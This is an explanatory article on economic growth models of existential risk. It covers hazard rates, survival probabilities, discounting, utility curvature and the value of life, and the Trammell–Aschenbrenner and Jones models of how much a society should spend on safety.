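# Economic growth models of existential risk and safety spending

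## Hazard rates, survival and welfare

Economic growth models of existential risk are models in which new technology makes people richer and also changes the chance that humanity destroys itself. Economists use them to estimate how much consumption a society should give up for safety, and whether the danger will ever pass. Part of the method comes from environmental economics. Since the 1970s, economists in that field have modelled catastrophes whose probability depends on a stock that a planner controls (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). The rest comes from research on how to value lives. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, used that research in *Life and Growth* (2016) to study technologies that bring both prosperity and deaths, and Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the framework to existential risk in 2020.

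*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Because the loss is permanent, it includes the welfare of every later year, whereas output recovers after a war or a pandemic. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh builds his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) on that difference. Gan instead models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might live through, so a probability from that paper is not interchangeable with a probability of extinction.

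### From a yearly chance to a chance of lasting for ever

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation that has survived to the year 2500 has a 0.1 percent chance of not surviving to 2501. At that rate, its probability of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 0.90.

The models usually let time run continuously instead of in yearly steps. At each instant the probability of having survived, S, shrinks at the proportional rate δ, so dS/dt = −δS. The solution, starting from S = 1, is

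S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The integral is the hazard rate added up over time. Taken to infinity, it gives cumulative risk, which can exceed 1 and so, despite its name, is not a probability. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The sum and the probability are nearly equal for small risks but diverge for large ones, so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a sum of 1.386.

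The long-run survival probability is e to the power of minus cumulative risk, so it is above zero only if cumulative risk is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human-made catastrophes, so a civilisation that "survives" in their model still eventually succumbs to an asteroid or something similar. They cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 per year.

Three paths that all start at 0.1 percent a year show how much turns on what the hazard does later.

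If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent per year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent, a millennium about 37 percent, and ten thousand years, roughly the age of agriculture, about 1 in 22,000. Under any constant positive hazard rate, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls toward zero.

Now let the hazard fall by 0.4 percent a year, which is the long-run rate of decline that the illustrative parameters of Trammell and Aschenbrenner imply. It halves every 173 years or so. Cumulative risk is 0.001 divided by 0.004, or 0.25, and the probability of permanent survival is about 78 percent. A third of the total risk falls in the first century and 98 percent of it in the first millennium. The answer is fairly sensitive to both inputs: double the starting hazard, or halve its rate of decline, and permanent survival drops to 61 percent. (The authors'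 own simulation gives about 65 percent, because the hazard there goes on rising for another 25 years or so before it turns.)

On the third path, the hazard rate is 0.1/(100 + t), where t is in years, so it halves after 100 years and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 900. It approaches zero, as on the second path, but its sum over time grows logarithmically without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually.

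| Chance of surviving | Constant hazard | Hazard falls 0.4% a year | Hazard falls like 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 78% | 79% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 78% | 63% |
| 1 million years | practically 0 | 78% | 40% |
| For ever | 0 | 78% | 0 |

For the first thousand years, the doomed path is slightly the safer of the two declining ones. Catastrophe on it is eventually certain, but on these numbers the chance of survival stays above one half for about 100,000 years. The phrase "survival is impossible", which recurs in this literature, means that the hazard sums to infinity over an unlimited future. It need not mean that people now alive, or their great-grandchildren, face much danger. The path that falls like 1/t is exactly the boundary case, because a hazard that falls like 1 over t to any power above 1 has a finite sum and leaves some chance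 of surviving forever.

### What moves the hazard rate

A bare path of hazard rates contains no economics. That comes in with the hazard function, the formula that makes the hazard depend on technology, consumption and safety effort. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

A is the technology level, defined as the highest consumption that current technology permits. The consumption share x is the fraction of this maximum that society keeps. Society gives up the rest, 1 − x, for safety, whether by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The constant δ̄ scales the hazard. The exponents α and β are elasticities, so a 1 percent rise in the technology level raises the hazard by about α percent, and a 1 percent rise in the consumption share raises it by about β percent.

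With the paper's illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x does not change. Giving up a tenth of feasible consumption multiplies the hazard by 0.9 squared, or 0.81, cutting it by 19 percent. Giving up a second tenth cuts it by only another 17 percent of its original level, so safety effort has diminishing returns.

Technology in this model grows exponentially. At 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years and multiplies by 7.4 in a century. If a society sacrificed nothing for safety, a hazard of 0.1 percent would therefore rise to 0.74 percent after a hundred years. The section "When optimal policy makes risk rise and then fall" discusses what could reverse that rise.

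Other papers use simpler forms. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes a constant hazard for as long as society runs a powerful AI, so running it for 40 years at 1 percent a year leaves a 67 percent chance of survival. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) has no hazard rate. It models a single danger that either strikes or does not at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending beforehand lowers its probability. Both papers write the risk as δ, which can be confusing because a δ of 1 percent is the total risk in the 2025 paper but an annual risk in the 2023 paper, where it compounds to 63 percent over a century of running the AI.

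### The planner and the discount rate

Survival probabilities alone cannot settle how much safety is worth buying, since safety costs consumption. Somebody has to choose, and the models assign the choice to a planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets spending for the whole society so as to maximise expected discounted welfare:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt.

The term u(C) is the welfare that people get per year from consuming C, and S(t) is the probability that anyone is still alive at time t. The remaining factor, e^(−ρt), is the weight the planner gives to welfare at time t, which falls at the discount rate ρ. At 2 percent a year, welfare 35 years away counts for half as much as welfare today, and welfare a century away counts for 14 percent as much. At 5 percent, as the Australian Treasury lecture points out, one life today outweighs more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

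A constant hazard rate δ has the same effect on total discounted welfare as an increase of δ in the discount rate ρ, because e^(−ρt) times e^(−δt) is e^(−(ρ+δ)t). That is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner can let ρ stand for impatience, for natural risks that nobody can avoid, or for a mixture of the two. The value of safety also depends heavily on the discount rate, so an impatient planner and a patient one can agree on every fact about the risk and still disagree enormously about how much to spend on reducing it. For example, a society whose welfare stays at one unit a year for as long as it lasts has total discounted welfare of 1/(ρ + δ). With ρ at 2 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent, the total is 47.6, and permanently eliminating the hazard would raise it to 50, a gain of 5 percent. With ρ at 0.1 percent, eliminating the same hazard would double the total from 500 to 1,000.

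### Utility and the worth of a life

The function u turns consumption into welfare. Most of these papers use some version of

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

with the natural logarithm of C taking its place when γ = 1. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. The parameter γ, utility curvature, governs how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If consumption doubles, the value of one more unit of it halves when γ is 1 and drops to a quarter when γ is 2.

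In most of economics, only differences in utility matter, so adding a constant to everyone's welfare changes nothing. In these models the zero point is essential, because the planner compares being alive with being dead. By convention, death has utility 0. The formula also gives 0 at C = 1, so C = 1 is the consumption level at which life is only just worth living, and consumption is measured in multiples of that level. Below it, the planner would consider extinction an improvement, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their economy above it.

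When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). If γ = 1.5, the ceiling is 2. Consumption at four times the bare minimum then gives a utility of 1.0, sixteen times gives 1.5 and a hundred times gives 1.8. A person at four times the minimum already has half the maximum possible welfare. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling. Going from four times the minimum to sixteen doubles welfare from 1.39 to 2.77, and going to 256 times doubles it again to 5.55. Much depends on this difference, including how the value of life changes as people get richer ("Why richer societies may pay more for safety").

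The curvature of the utility function also lowers the value of future dollars. If γ is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, an extra dollar loses 3 percent of its welfare value each year because its recipients are richer. If ρ is also 2 percent, the planner discounts dollars at 5 percent. The 3 percent applies only to dollars, so the planner discounts the welfare of being alive at ρ alone. A rate taken from financial markets or from the appraisal of roads and dams is therefore wrong for survival.

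Economists locate an actual society on the utility curve using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death divided by the size of that risk. If people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use about this figure, according to Jones's 2025 paper, and it implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk. The value describes how people trade money against small risks, not the amount they would accept in exchange for certain death.

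In the 2023 paper, Jones spreads $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which makes each year worth $250,000, or about six times an annual consumption of $40,000. In the model this ratio is u(C) divided by C times marginal utility, so setting it to six determines the consumption level at which life is barely worth living. For γ = 2, that level is one seventh of today's US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. For logarithmic utility, it is near $100 a year, which is hard to take literally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner aim for a ratio of four because their planner acts for every country advanced enough to deploy the dangerous technology, not just the United States. With their γ of 1.5, present consumption is about nine times the level at which life is barely worth living.

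The models make a large assumption when they apply the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from people's choices about small risks to themselves, to the death of everybody at once. The mathematics allows this because, as Jones notes in *Life and Growth*, the same mortality rate can describe either a chance that all people die together or a steady trickle of separate deaths. According to notes on one of his talks from Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, a planner who simply adds up everyone's welfare treats 10 percent of people dying like a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. Many people would reject that equivalence, because survivors can rebuild after a partial loss but extinction leaves nobody to do so. On their view, dollar figures based on individual willingness to pay leave out part of what extinction would destroy.

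### What such a model can establish

Given a hazard function, a growth rate and a utility function, a model of this kind yields the best level of safety spending and the resulting chance of survival, and it shows which assumption the result depends on. It cannot measure today's risk. The Australian Treasury lecture notes that insurers know about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year because house fires are common. No comparable record exists for human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set their present-day hazard at 0.1 percent to match a figure from the Stern Review of climate economics (2007). Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent hazards in *The A.I. Dilemma* "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the economic forces at work. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe this century is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.18 percent a year,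 but it is a considered judgement, not an observation. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, either. The 78 percent chance of permanent survival on the second path is therefore only as credible as the two assumptions that produce it, a hazard of 0.1 percent and a decline in that hazard of 0.4 percent a year.

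## Why richer societies may pay more for safety

Something would have to cause the hazard rate to fall by 0.4 percent a year, especially if new technology keeps adding dangers. The usual proposed cause is rising wealth. As people get richer, they may spend a rising share of their income on staying alive, which would make safety what economists call a luxury. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that "safety is a luxury," and their case for expecting a safer future rests on this wealth effect. Whether the effect exists, and how strong it is, depends mainly on utility curvature, γ.

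### What a year of life is worth

The effect shows up in the value of a year of life, measured in units of yearly consumption:

v = u(C) / (u′(C)·C).

The numerator is the welfare a person loses by losing the year. Dividing it by marginal utility, u′(C), which is the welfare from one more unit of consumption, converts the loss into consumption. Dividing by C then expresses the loss as a multiple of the person's annual consumption. For the utility function in these models, v equals (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or ln C when γ = 1.

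Suppose consumption doubles from 5 to 10 times the level at which life is barely worth living. If γ is 1, v rises from 1.6 to 2.3. If γ is 2, v rises from 4 to 9, mostly because giving up a unit of consumption lowers utility by much less than before. Marginal utility falls from 1/25 to 1/100, while utility, which cannot exceed 1 in this case, rises only from 0.8 to 0.9.

To remove a 1 percent chance of losing the coming year, a person would pay about v percent of that year's consumption. At γ = 2, that share rises from 4 percent to 9 percent when income doubles, so the payment more than quadruples. With γ below 1, the ratio v soon levels off. At γ = 0.5, it rises from 1.1 to 1.4 with the same doubling and can never exceed 2.

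### Research as Russian roulette

Jones built a theory of growth around this ratio in *Life and Growth* (2016). In a draft of the article, Jones (2013) starts with a simple version that treats research as Russian roulette. Each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π, the research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g. With probability π, it kills the generation. Death has utility 0, so research is worthwhile when

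(1 − π) · u(C(1 + g)) > u(C).

For small gains, this is approximately g > v · π/(1 − π). The gain g and the risk π are constant, so the decision depends on v. If v rises without limit, research eventually stops being worth the risk.

This example assumes that success would raise consumption by 80 percent, roughly the effect of 2 percent annual growth over 30 years, and that the chance of disaster is 5 percent. Both numbers are invented. The last column below shows how much richer Americans would have to become before research stopped, if v is six for the United States today, as Jones assumes.

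| γ | v at C = 5 | v at C = 10 | Research stops at C = | Multiple of US consumption today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | never | – |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 71,000 | 176 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 34 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 9.4 | 1.35 |

Growth continues forever if γ is below 1, provided the gain is large enough relative to the risk. It eventually halts if γ is 1 or more, but the timing depends heavily on γ. At 2 percent annual growth, Americans would reach the stopping point in about 15 years if γ is 2 and in about 260 years if γ is 1.

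The disaster in this game kills one generation but does not cause extinction, because another takes its place. Each generation cares only about itself. Jones later studied a similar gamble on AI in which everyone's survival is at stake ("How much extinction risk to accept for AI-driven growth").

### When research can also save lives

The roulette model leaves out vaccines, seat belts and pollution scrubbers. In Jones's richer model, scientists can invent either consumption goods or life-saving goods, and workers can make either. A 1 percent rise in life-saving goods per person lowers the mortality rate by ε percent. (Jones writes β for this elasticity, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner use β for a different one.)

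The best ratio of workers in life-saving to workers in consumption equals ε times the mortality rate times the value of a life relative to yearly consumption. As the economy grows, that relative value rises at a rate proportional to γ − 1. But mortality falls at a rate proportional to ε, leaving fewer deaths to prevent. The best ratio therefore rises if γ exceeds 1 + ε.

If γ is above 1 + ε, the share of people working on safety rises toward 100 percent, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. If γ is below 1 + ε, the economy shifts toward consumption, which then grows as fast as technology allows. Mortality still falls, but safety takes a shrinking share of the economy. If γ equals 1 + ε, the shares settle at constant values. Life can therefore become steadily more valuable relative to consumption while the best share of spending on safety falls, as happens when γ is 1.2 and ε is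 0.3.

The slowdown can be large. When γ exceeds 1 + ε, consumption in the long run grows at

(1 + ε(1 + k)) / (1 + (γ − 1)(1 + k))

times its feasible rate, where k is the ratio of long-run income growth per person to population growth. With γ = 2, ε = 0.25 and k = 1, that is one half. Over a range of plausible values, Jones gets between 33 and 79 percent, with an average of 56. GDP per person does not slow down in the long run, because life-saving goods count toward it.

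Consumption growth stops in the roulette model because growth itself creates the danger, and stopping it is the only way to be safe. In the richer model, safety depends on the amount of life-saving goods. New consumption ideas are harmless and only compete with safety research for scientists, so growth slows but never stops. Jones concedes that economists have little information for choosing between these assumptions.

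### Pollution, extinction and lost income

Environmental economists had already found a similar pattern. In *Are There Limits to Growth?*, Stokey (1998) built a model in which pollution first rises and then falls as income grows. Andreoni and Levinson (2001) explain that below a threshold of economic activity, society can use only the dirtiest technology, so pollution rises in proportion to income. Above the threshold, cleaner technologies become available, and pollution peaks sharply and declines. In Stokey's model, continued growth then depends on whether ever stricter regulation is compatible with a constant return on capital. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function is closely analogous to Stokey's formula for environmental damage.

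Pollution and extinction differ, however, in how their costs change with income. Pollution in models like Stokey's subtracts a separate amount from welfare, as Jones points out, so a given amount of smog costs a rich person no more welfare than a poor one. Only the pain of paying for the clean-up changes. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs welfare in proportion to C^(1−γ), which falls with income when γ is above 1 and stays constant when γ = 1. Extinction destroys u(C) itself, which grows with income. Logarithmic utility therefore produces a wealth effect for extinction but none for pollution. (Even for extinction, the logarithmic effect is too weak to allow long-run survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which needs γ above 1, as "When optimal policy makes risk rise and then fall" explains.)

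Baranzini and Bourguignon (1995), in *Is Sustainable Growth Optimal?*, include human extinction in a growth model. They count growth as sustainable only if consumption never falls over an infinite future, which requires a zero probability of extinction. Under certain conditions, the path that maximises welfare meets this standard, because the planner gives up growth to make survival certain. These conditions depend on how developed the society is at the start and on the elasticity of utility with respect to consumption. That elasticity, u′(C)·C/u(C), equals 1/v, so the conditions also depend on the value of a year of life. For some discount rates, no optimal path exists. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, the path that maximises welfare never quite minimises the risk.

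The wealth effect disappears if a catastrophe only makes people poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, model each catastrophe as the loss of a fraction of consumption. In their simplest example, with γ = 2 and two periods, society would give up a third of its consumption in both periods to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy half of consumption in the second. A society ten times richer would also give up a third, because the loss is a fixed proportion of consumption and, with this kind of utility function, the proportion society would give up to prevent such a loss doesn't depend on income.

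Martin and Pindyck's main result concerns several catastrophes at once. Suppose two catastrophes threaten, and preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption. Society would pay up to 40 percent to prevent either one while the other still threatens, so both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet the best policy is to prevent only one, because paying for that leaves society poorer, and it would then give up only 33 percent of its remaining consumption to prevent the other. The same problem arises with any set of safety programmes large enough to change a society's total consumption.

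### Evidence on γ and on health spending

Economists estimate γ from behaviour unrelated to extinction. Research in finance and macroeconomics puts it between 2 and 5, according to Martin and Pindyck. Jones surveyed the evidence in 2013 and found that values above 1.5 were common in work on asset prices and labour supply. Results are more mixed in studies of how readily people shift spending from one year to another. The traditional view, which several careful studies support, is consistent with γ above 1.3, but two of the studies Jones cites suggest a value below 1. The models use a single γ to govern attitudes to risk, the timing of spending and the value of life, but one value may not fit all three.

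The most direct test is how the value of a statistical life changes with income. In the model, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v percent, or γ + 0.17 percent when v is six. Jones cites a 2003 meta-analysis by Viscusi and Aldy, which found that across studies the value of life rises less than in proportion to income. Taken at face value, this result puts γ below about 0.83, in which case v would fall as people got richer. But Costa and Kahn, and separately Hammitt, Liu and Liu, looked at changes over time and found the value of life rising about twice as fast as income, which implies a γ of nearly 2. Changes over time are closer to what the growth models describe, but two studies are limited evidence for a theory.

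Health spending has risen as a share of GDP, as the wealth effect predicts. Jones reports that the US share rose from about 5 percent in 1960 to more than 17 percent by the early 2010s, and that the share also rose in every OECD country with data. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), attribute the American rise to the falling marginal utility of other consumption and the rising value of life, and project a share of 33 percent by the middle of this century. Health's share of US research and development spending also rose, from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. Clancy, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), notes that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. He describes all of this evidence as correlational.

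These trends also give a rough figure for ε. Between 1960 and 2007, US mortality fell by 1.2 percent a year while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year, a ratio of 0.29. That is probably too high, since it assumes that health spending caused the entire decline. With ε at 0.29, the economy should shift toward safety if γ is above about 1.3, as it is in most estimates from finance and macroeconomics.

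The trends may have other explanations, though. Insurance and government programmes affect health spending, and medical research may simply go where there is money to be made. Health spending also includes knee replacements and cosmetic surgery but leaves out safer roads. Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used oil prices to isolate changes in local incomes in the southern United States, and found that a 1 percent rise in income increased hospital spending by only 0.7 percent. Jones answers that those changes were temporary and local, so people might not adjust their health care to them as they would to lasting growth.

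### From private risks to extinction

The evidence on γ applies to extinction better than the rest, because γ describes how people value consumption, whatever threatens them. The estimate of ε does not apply, because it measures how well health spending prevents ordinary deaths, and doctors have millions of cases to learn from.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) extend their earlier work to disasters that kill people and estimate that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of consumption to avoid major pandemics. They consider the value of a statistical life suitable for this purpose because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. By that criterion, it is also suitable for an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. But their model assumes that a pandemic leaves survivors whose consumption does not change, which would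 not be true of extinction.

The people in Jones's model are also selfish, although he notes that his results would hold if they cared about future generations. Such concern would make preventing extinction more valuable, so private willingness to pay may be too low an estimate of that value. Health data cannot show whether this concern grows with income.

A bigger difficulty is that people may value safety and still not buy it. Patients get most of the benefit of their own treatment, but a country that pays to prevent human extinction gets only a small part of the benefit, and other countries get the rest without paying. Health spending could therefore rise with income while spending on extinction risk stayed low, even if people valued both kinds of safety equally. Real governments face this problem, although a planner who chooses for everyone would not (see "When no single planner sets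 safety spending").

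## Dividing research and labour between consumption and safety

A planner choosing for the whole world has to decide how many people should work on safety and how many of those should do research. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled this choice as a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The figures below come from his September 2019 draft. The Global Priorities Institute published a version in 2020.

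Aschenbrenner's model takes its two sectors, consumption and safety, from Jones's *Life and Growth* but changes two assumptions about the danger. Consumption is harmless in Jones's model, but in Aschenbrenner's it raises the hazard by bringing more emissions, more powerful AI and more hazardous biotechnology. Jones also measures life-saving goods per person, whereas Aschenbrenner uses totals, because the risk of a nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads.

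### Four jobs and a hazard function

Everyone in the model has one of four jobs: making consumption goods, making safety goods, researching consumption or researching safety. Safety goods include pollution controls, secure laboratories and even non-proliferation treaties. Output in each sector depends on its workers and its stock of ideas:

C = (consumption ideas)^a × (consumption workers)

H = (safety ideas)^a × (safety workers)

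Scientists add to the stock of ideas in their own sector:

new ideas per year = (scientists)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

Here λ is at most 1 and φ is below 1, so a constant number of scientists increases the stock by a smaller percentage each year. Steady growth requires more and more scientists, and in the long run only a growing population can supply them. If population grows at rate n and the shares of the four jobs stay fixed, output per person grows at kn, where k = aλ/(1 − φ), as in Jones's model. If n is 1 percent and k is 1, output per person grows by 1 percent a year and total output by 2 percent.

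The hazard rate depends on the total output of both sectors:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−b).

A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety output lowers it by about b percent. (In the previous section, ε measured how strongly life-saving goods reduce mortality; the nearest equivalent here is b.) The formula reflects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which is that the danger depends on how fast protective technologies advance relative to harmful ones.

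### What happens when everything doubles

Doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−b). Aschenbrenner calls this the scale effect, and it decides most of what follows.

His simulations use ε = 0.4 and b = 0.3. With those values, doubling the whole economy raises the hazard by 7 percent. If consumption alone doubled, safety output would have to rise about 2.5-fold to keep the hazard unchanged. If society keeps the same share of people in each job while total output grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard grows by 0.2 percent a year. Starting from 0.1 percent, it reaches 0.74 percent after a thousand years, and the chance of surviving that long is 4 percent.

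With the two numbers swapped (ε = 0.3 and b = 0.4), each doubling of the economy cuts the hazard by 7 percent, and it falls by 0.2 percent a year. Cumulative risk is 0.5, so the probability of permanent survival is 61 percent, although safety's share of the economy never rises.

Aschenbrenner argues from history that ε is greater than b. Over the past century, world output grew many times over, and so, arguably, did the risk of technological catastrophe. If safety's share of the economy did not shrink in that time, the formula implies that ε exceeds b. He found no good data on the share, but nobody was spending anything on nuclear disarmament or AI safety two hundred years ago, so it has probably risen. However, this inference depends on the formula being right. Much of the increase in risk came with the invention of nuclear weapons in 1945, and such a sudden jump is weak evidence of how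 the hazard responds to a gradual doubling of output.

### Why labour moves towards safety

With fixed shares, ε above b means certain catastrophe. A planner can change the shares, and the best division of workers satisfies

(safety workers)/(consumption workers) = bδV / (1 − εδV).

V is the value of surviving, which is the discounted value of all future welfare, measured in years of present consumption. A 1 percent rise in safety output lowers the hazard, δ, by b percent, which is worth bδV percent of a year's consumption. A 1 percent rise in consumption is worth 1 percent of a year's consumption, minus the εδV percent that people lose because the hazard rises by ε percent. A similar comparison determines how scientists are divided between consumption and safety research, with an adjustment for how long each kind of idea will stay useful.

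In the simulation's values for the present, a year of life is worth four times annual consumption, the discount rate is 2 percent and the hazard is 0.1 percent. V is therefore roughly 4 divided by 0.021, or 190 years of consumption, and the formula gives a best share of safety workers of about 6 percent. If people become 2.8 times richer and γ is 1.5, a year of life is worth eight times annual consumption, and at the same hazard the best share doubles to 12 percent.

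In the long run the denominator matters most. The product δV cannot exceed 1/ε, because beyond that point the danger from an extra unit of consumption would outweigh the pleasure of consuming it. If γ is above 1, V grows without limit as people get richer, so δ has to shrink. This holds at any positive discount rate and doesn't require people to become more patient or more altruistic.

The ceiling on the hazard falls slowly, however. Guaranteeing a hazard below 0.01 percent a year with ε at 0.4 would require V to reach 25,000, which at γ = 1.5 means people would have to be about 7,000 times as rich as today. If γ is below 1, V levels off relative to consumption, and if ε also exceeds b, the hazard settles at a positive constant. At γ = 1, the hazard falls roughly as 1/t, which is too slow for its sum over time to be finite.

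### When no division of labour is enough

Even moving nearly everybody into safety work may not reduce the hazard. If consumption per person is held constant, total consumption still grows with population, which raises the hazard by εn a year. Safety output grows at (1 + k)n, which lowers the hazard by b(1 + k)n. The hazard therefore falls only if ε is below b(1 + k). Above that limit, the only way to contain the hazard is to let consumption per person shrink for ever, which eventually makes life worse than death.

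| | ε below b | ε between b and b(1 + k) | ε above b(1 + k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Hazard falls; survival possible | Hazard grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Hazard grows without limit; catastrophe certain |
| Planner, γ at most 1 | Hazard falls; survival possible | Hazard levels off or falls too slowly; catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
| Planner, γ above 1 | Hazard falls; survival possible | Hazard can rise and then fall; survival possible | Catastrophe certain |

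The draft takes a range for k of one half to 2 from earlier work by Jones and Paul Romer, which puts the limit on ε/b between 1.5 and 3. The values in the simulation give a ratio of 1.33, just below that range. If k is one half, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.26 makes catastrophe inevitable. Evidence that research is getting harder suggests a low k, and Aschenbrenner calls the case where catastrophe is inevitable "surprisingly possible".

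Aschenbrenner nevertheless concentrates on the middle column with γ above 1, partly because nothing anyone does can change long-run survival in the hopeless case. This gives altruists a reason to act as if the middle column were true, but it isn't evidence that the column is true. In the comments on his forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), one reader objected that a doomed civilisation might still last for tens of millions of years, and that extending its life would be very valuable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds with a chance of very long survival are far more valuable, but agreed that the other case needed more thought.

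### Faster growth, booms and stagnation

The simulation starts from the values already given, with population growing by 1 percent a year and 95 percent of workers producing consumption goods. The hazard at first rises from today's 0.1 percent because the scale effect outweighs the growing demand for safety. Workers move into safety early, and scientists follow later. Eventually safety output grows fast enough to make the hazard decline exponentially. Aschenbrenner named this path the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve for pollution. Given the assumed present hazard, the probability of permanent survival from today is 19.3 percent.

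The process takes many centuries. If k is 1, consumption per person grows by only 0.22 percent a year in the long run, although 1 percent is feasible, and the hazard falls by 0.11 percent a year, halving about every 620 years. Nearly the whole workforce eventually works on safety, but consumption keeps growing because the number of people working on it still rises as their share falls, and their technology improves.

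Risk rises for a long time even under an ideal planner. The planner has the same 2 percent discount rate as the public, and at that rate the best policy is to accept more danger now in order to consume more. Aschenbrenner concludes that the increase in risk over the past century is not necessarily a market failure.

To test the effect of faster growth, he doubles population growth to 2 percent for 30 years, as a stand-in for anything that makes the economy permanently larger. The hazard rises faster at first, and even several hundred years later an observer would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But because people get richer sooner, they shift research and labour into safety sooner, and the hazard starts to fall earlier. The cumulative hazard drops from 1.65 to 1.57, which raises the probability of permanent survival from 19.3 to 20.8 percent.

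A temporary boom has the opposite effect. If population grows by 2 percent for 40 years and then not at all for the next 40, the economy ends up where it would have been anyway. People bear the extra danger of the boom without becoming permanently richer, and the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. A bust followed by a recovery raises the chance of survival.

If slower growth leaves people permanently poorer, they spend longer on the dangerous part of the curve. Aschenbrenner made this argument to a general audience in *Securing Posterity* (Works in Progress, 2020), concluding that "safe stagnation" is more dangerous than growth. In the draft, the hazard stays constant if growth stops for good, so a catastrophe eventually happens.

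That is slightly too bleak under the model's equations, because a constant number of safety scientists would still make progress, though more and more slowly. If k and λ are both 1, b is 0.3 and consumption is constant, the hazard falls in proportion to t^(−0.3). Its sum over time is still infinite, so catastrophe remains certain, but it comes later than it would if the hazard stayed constant.

Aschenbrenner also compares growth with patience as ways of making people care about safety. For people who are already well off, doubling consumption at γ = 1.5 raises the value of survival as much as cutting the discount rate from 2 to 1.41 percent. The equivalent cut is only to 1.87 percent at γ = 1.1, and to 1 percent at γ = 2. This comparison doesn't settle whether it is easier to double a society's income or to persuade its government to use a lower discount rate, though persuasion looks much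 easier at low values of γ.

### How much depends on the formula

These results all depend on a hazard function that nobody has estimated, and fairly small changes to it can reverse them. The most serious objection is that ε and b may not stay constant. Present safety technologies may be much weaker than later ones. For instance, mature, well-functioning AI could greatly improve a society's ability to protect itself.

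Suppose that ε is 0.75, b is 0.4 and k is one half. If these values never change, the model gives society no chance of permanent survival. Suppose also that the hazard starts at 0.1 percent, the shares of labour stay fixed and population grows by 1 percent a year. After 200 years, better safety technology raises b to 1.25 without any sudden jump in the hazard. The hazard climbs to 0.29 percent by then and afterwards falls by 0.75 percent a year. Cumulative risk is about 0.74, so the chance of permanent survival is 48 percent, although an economist who measured the initial ε and b perfectly would have estimated it at zero.

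A society can also shift production and consumption towards far safer goods, which would in effect lower ε without making anyone poor. In the hopeless case, the planner has to choose between extinction and misery only because the model has a single consumption good. A real government could ban the most dangerous technologies and move resources from luxuries to carbon capture or disease surveillance.

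The hazard in the model depends on the volume of goods produced rather than on knowledge of how to make them, so a thousand laboratories making exotic organisms are more dangerous than one. But with AI, the first system may do the damage, and the number of copies that follow may hardly matter. Defenders of the model answer that an idea harms nobody until someone builds it. That seems right for nuclear weapons, but less so for research where the experiment itself could go wrong.

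A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that if growth stopped, the hazard should drop because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The reply was that the hazard does depend partly on "experiments that might go wrong", which the model leaves out, but that most of the present risk probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. In the reply's illustration, stopping growth might lower the hazard from 1 percent per century to 0.8 percent. The dispute depends on how much of the hazard comes from inventing new dangers, which nobody has measured.

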